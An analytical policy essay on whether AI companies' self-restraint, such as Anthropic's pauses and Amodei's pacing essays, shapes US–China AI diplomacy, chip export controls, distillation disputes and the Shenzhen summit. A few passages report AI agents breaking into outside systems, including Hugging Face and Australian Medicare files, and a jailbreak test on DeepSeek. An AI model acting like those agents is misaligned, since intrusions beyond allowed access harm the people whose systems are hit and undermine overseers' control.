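Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each new release was safe. That sounds firmer than the company's policy, since in February Anthropic had removed its general promise to stop even if other developers didn't. A delegate who knew this would have had reason to ask whether Anthropic would follow the policy or Amodei's promise. The six-week delay to pretraining in November is consistent with the promise, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a year.

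Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that governments "should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", because the race comes from the companies' own choices. The race models suggest that he is partly right, since one company gains little by stopping alone but still chooses whether to enter the race. Bengio still wanted binding international rules, so he and Amodei disagreed more about who was to blame than about what governments should do.

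### When restraint encourages an agreement

A company's restraint could reassure other governments so much that they see no need for rules. There was little sign of this outside Washington in the September debate. Miliband concluded from the companies' warnings that rules were needed, and Amodei told the council that the problem was "bigger than any one company". The US government has accepted voluntary controls in place of binding ones, but Trump opposed global rules anyway. The effect may be larger in countries that have no strong view, where a minister looking for a reason to wait could quote Amodei's promise.

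Governments are more willing to agree when a developer backs its restraint with evidence they can check. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos would have looked more like marketing if Britain's institute hadn't tested the model and published the results. Warnings without such evidence have had less effect. Ya Libnan notes that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new laws and no real enforcement.

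When a company seems unreliable, a government's response depends on its other options. The EU can make legal demands because it has a large market. A country with less market power has more reason to build or buy an alternative, which may protect it from a sudden cut-off but make it less interested in a common rule. Britain has neither the EU's market nor a frontier developer of its own, and its access was interrupted in September. It still chose diplomacy, probably because the institute gives it influence it would lose by quarrelling openly with the companies.

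When a company withholds a finished model, foreign governments and banks that want to use or test it can feel excluded, as the German central bank did in April. Delaying training takes nothing away from them, so Anthropic's November delay was less likely to cause resentment abroad than its handling of Mythos. However, foreign officials have a much harder time confirming that a delay is real.

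## How China responds, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Britain and the European Union mostly want access to American models. China has developers that compete with American companies, so it can benefit from an American company's restraint without approving of it. Chinese developers also have less freedom than American ones to decide how careful to be. Since 2023, they have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the assessment deals largely with political content. An American company that hopes to slow Chinese AI by example therefore has to influence the government in Beijing as well as the developers.

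### What a pause gives Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Bessent was about to lead the American side in AI talks with China. He was making the free-riding argument, that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited.

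Chinese developers could also gain customers. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones. Several of the strongest are also open-weight, which limits how long an American company can withhold a capability. The Korea Times adds that Xi Jinping presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, so an agreement to keep the most dangerous models closed would require him to give up part of a policy he promotes abroad.

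However, Chinese developers could gain on American rivals that had paused without speeding up themselves. They are short of chips, and an American pause wouldn't give them more. Chhabra (2025), who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told US senators that China lags meaningfully only in computing power and is also investing heavily in energy and talent. An analysis cited by Anthropic projected that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. If those figures are right, an American pause would shrink the US lead, but Chinese developers would have little spare capacity to train faster in response.

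### Distillation

Chinese developers may also be improving their models through distillation, which means training them on the answers of competitors' models. In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT in this way. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

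The ministry is right that distillation is common. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can hardly check those figures, because the records belong to Anthropic.

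If the accusation is true, it weakens the free-riding argument. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. A developer that depends on copying slows down when there is nothing new to copy. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind, advance at the usual American pace, and owe a third of that pace to distillation. If every American company stopped for a year, the Chinese developers would catch up after six months. In the remaining six months they would make only four months' worth of progress, because they would have no newer American models to distill.

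The third is invented, and a four-month Chinese lead would still alarm Washington. But a company can't easily argue both that its Chinese rivals rely on copying and that they would advance at full speed with nothing to copy. Staged access also makes distillation harder in a way that a filter on a public model doesn't. Only about fifty organisations used Mythos Preview, so there were far fewer accounts for collecting its answers.

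### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the first sixteen Seoul signatories, had not published a safety policy by December 2025. Signing also did not keep Zhipu off the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 because it believed the company was helping to modernise China's military.

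In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can do. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments don't include the Seoul promise to stop development if the risks become intolerable.

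The closest Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's original policy came from two organisations that don't make the leading commercial models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. In their first tests no model crossed a red line, but they couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. Thresholds of this kind reached China within two years of Anthropic's policy, but the framework doesn't bind other developers, and it spread through research and summits rather than through the competition for staff and customers that Amodei describes.

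There is also some evidence that Chinese products fall short of the promises. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and later models may do better.

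The Chinese government has done more since then. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage those risks. But his main concern differs from Amodei's. The Korea Times reports that he warned that AI controlled by hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. A US-China agreement could cover attacks on infrastructure, which both countries fear, but the United States would be unlikely to help Beijing protect its ideology.

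None of these documents commits a Chinese company to slowing down. No Chinese developer is known to have postponed a model in response to the American pauses of 2026.

### Beijing's reaction to the September essay

The Chinese foreign ministry answered Amodei within two days. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September, in a translation carried by the Los Angeles Times. A journalist had asked him about calls from Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI down, and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security. In Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, Guo asks all parties to promote AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. He objects to "threat narratives" but takes no position on a slowdown.

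An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher, describing the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper is often more combative than the foreign ministry, so Guo's answer, which left room for talks, is the better guide to what Beijing might accept.

Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump thought the plan would help China, while Global Times thought it was designed to hold China back, because they were reacting to different parts of it. An American slowdown would shorten the American lead, and chip controls would lengthen it again.

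Amodei wrote in his essay that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, and also that pacing the whole field would require Chinese cooperation. Beijing responded mostly to the first claim. That warning may have persuaded readers in Washington that he wasn't naive about China, but it also gave Chinese officials an easy reason to ignore the rest of the essay.

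### Asking for talks and for chip controls

Anthropic has supported chip controls for much longer than it has supported a slowdown. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at a lower cost, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that this made the controls even more important. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. In November Amodei still wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

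He considers these compatible because the lead gives American companies time to slow down. He insists that pacing must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A company that waits 90 days gives up about half of a six-month lead. If chip controls slow Chinese developers in the meantime, it gives up less, and American companies have enough of a lead left to wait again. The controls would also offer some protection if China agreed to slow down and then cheated, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

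Amodei's position has some historical support. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles while Western countries were still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc, so rivals can evidently sign a safety agreement without trading freely. But that treaty removed the same kind of missile from both sides, whereas Amodei's plan would have China limit its AI while the United States also limits China's supply of chips.

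Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this problem in the Los Angeles Times. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She thinks each country mainly wants to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

Some Western critics go further. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and set off an arms race neither wanted. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks how a small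 advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

If the export controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to cooperate. The ozone treaty also restricted trade, but a country could escape the restrictions by joining. Zhipu signed the safety commitments in Seoul, and the United States still added it to the Entity List. "Holding the line" offers Beijing nothing in exchange for restraint. A government could instead offer to license more chips for data centres that inspectors are allowed to visit.

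It's unclear how much Beijing would concede in return for such an offer. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they are trying to develop their own chips. The Chinese government seems willing to accept a shortage now so that Washington has less power over it later. If so, chips are a weaker bargaining tool than Huawei's small share of world capacity suggests, and will weaken further as Chinese production improves.

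Anthropic's support for the controls also shouldn't count as restraint, because the losses fall on Nvidia, which loses sales, and on Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which lose access to chips. Amodei may well be right about the danger, but foreign governments learn less about a company's sincerity when it asks for limits on its rivals than when it delays its own model.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

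US and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round of talks under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in late September. After the second summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House said they had also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". It said the next meeting of the dialogue would take place by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel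 or what each side would have to tell the other.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would be useful because each country could then tell what the other means when it calls a model dangerous.

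Five days later the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It filed the text on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already restricted the sale of such chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. Suppliers and data centres now need a licence if a centre anywhere in the world gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power.

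The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for ordinary business use without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

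The rule may not survive in court because, like the June order against Anthropic's models, it raises doubts about BIS's authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill in Congress that would give it this authority.

BIS (2026) says the chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. So Bessent's own department wrote the rule while he was preparing the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi did not cancel the meeting. He and Trump talked for about an hour, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly tone and hand-holding.

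### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, published by Global Times (2026). Bessent gave a narrower but firmer account on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

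| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both sides agreed to use | Still "artificial intelligence" in November |
| Human control | A human involved in any major military action | AI in general stays under human control |
| Form of that statement | Bessent's television interview | Xi's words, through Xinhua |
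| Chip rule | Needed to stop companies getting round existing limits | A new source of friction that Washington should address |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to its words. Nothing published from the Shenzhen talks forbids a Chinese general from letting AI choose targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the armed forces need clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

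Neither statement limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer could let its models build their successors at full speed and still say that people were in control.

### What the companies contributed

The companies' warnings of 2026 had little influence on Xi's words, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same phrase about human control in October 2023. The talks also originated before the essays on pacing. The Center for American Progress described the September talks as a follow-up to the presidents' meeting in May.

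The incident channel is more plausibly linked to company conduct, though to companies' failures rather than their restraint. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two summits, and other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Bessent focused on setting up the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit. No official has publicly said that the break-ins prompted it, but they are the kind of incident it could handle. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as one did with Australia's Medicare files, Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States and might suspect the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident.

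The call can happen only if Washington knows about an intrusion, and Washington depends on the company to report it. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins only by reviewing old test runs. The channel would work much better if American developers were legally required to search for such intrusions and report them within days. A developer that voluntarily sets up these searches would do more for the agreement than one that calls for cooperation in general terms.

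The timing of the chip rule is consistent with company influence, since Amodei asked for action on remote access in September and the government acted in November. But BIS had wanted the power for some time, and the government was also under pressure over chips reaching China. Lawyers expected close questioning from the new Congress. Anthropic probably added to existing support for the rule rather than creating it.

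The Shenzhen meeting is also modest evidence for Amodei's view that talks and controls can coexist, because China kept talking on the day the rule took effect. But China gave up almost nothing at the meeting. The objection from Lee and others is about commitments that require large sacrifices, such as a limit on training, and neither government has yet proposed one to the other.

The company pauses seem to have had no effect so far. OpenAI paused after its own models misbehaved, which gives Beijing no particular reason to stop Chinese developers. Anthropic didn't postpone pretraining until eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, too late to influence it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Chinese regulators then ask developers for a similar delay, or a Chinese developer lets in outside evaluators, the American pauses will have had an influence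 that wasn't visible in November.
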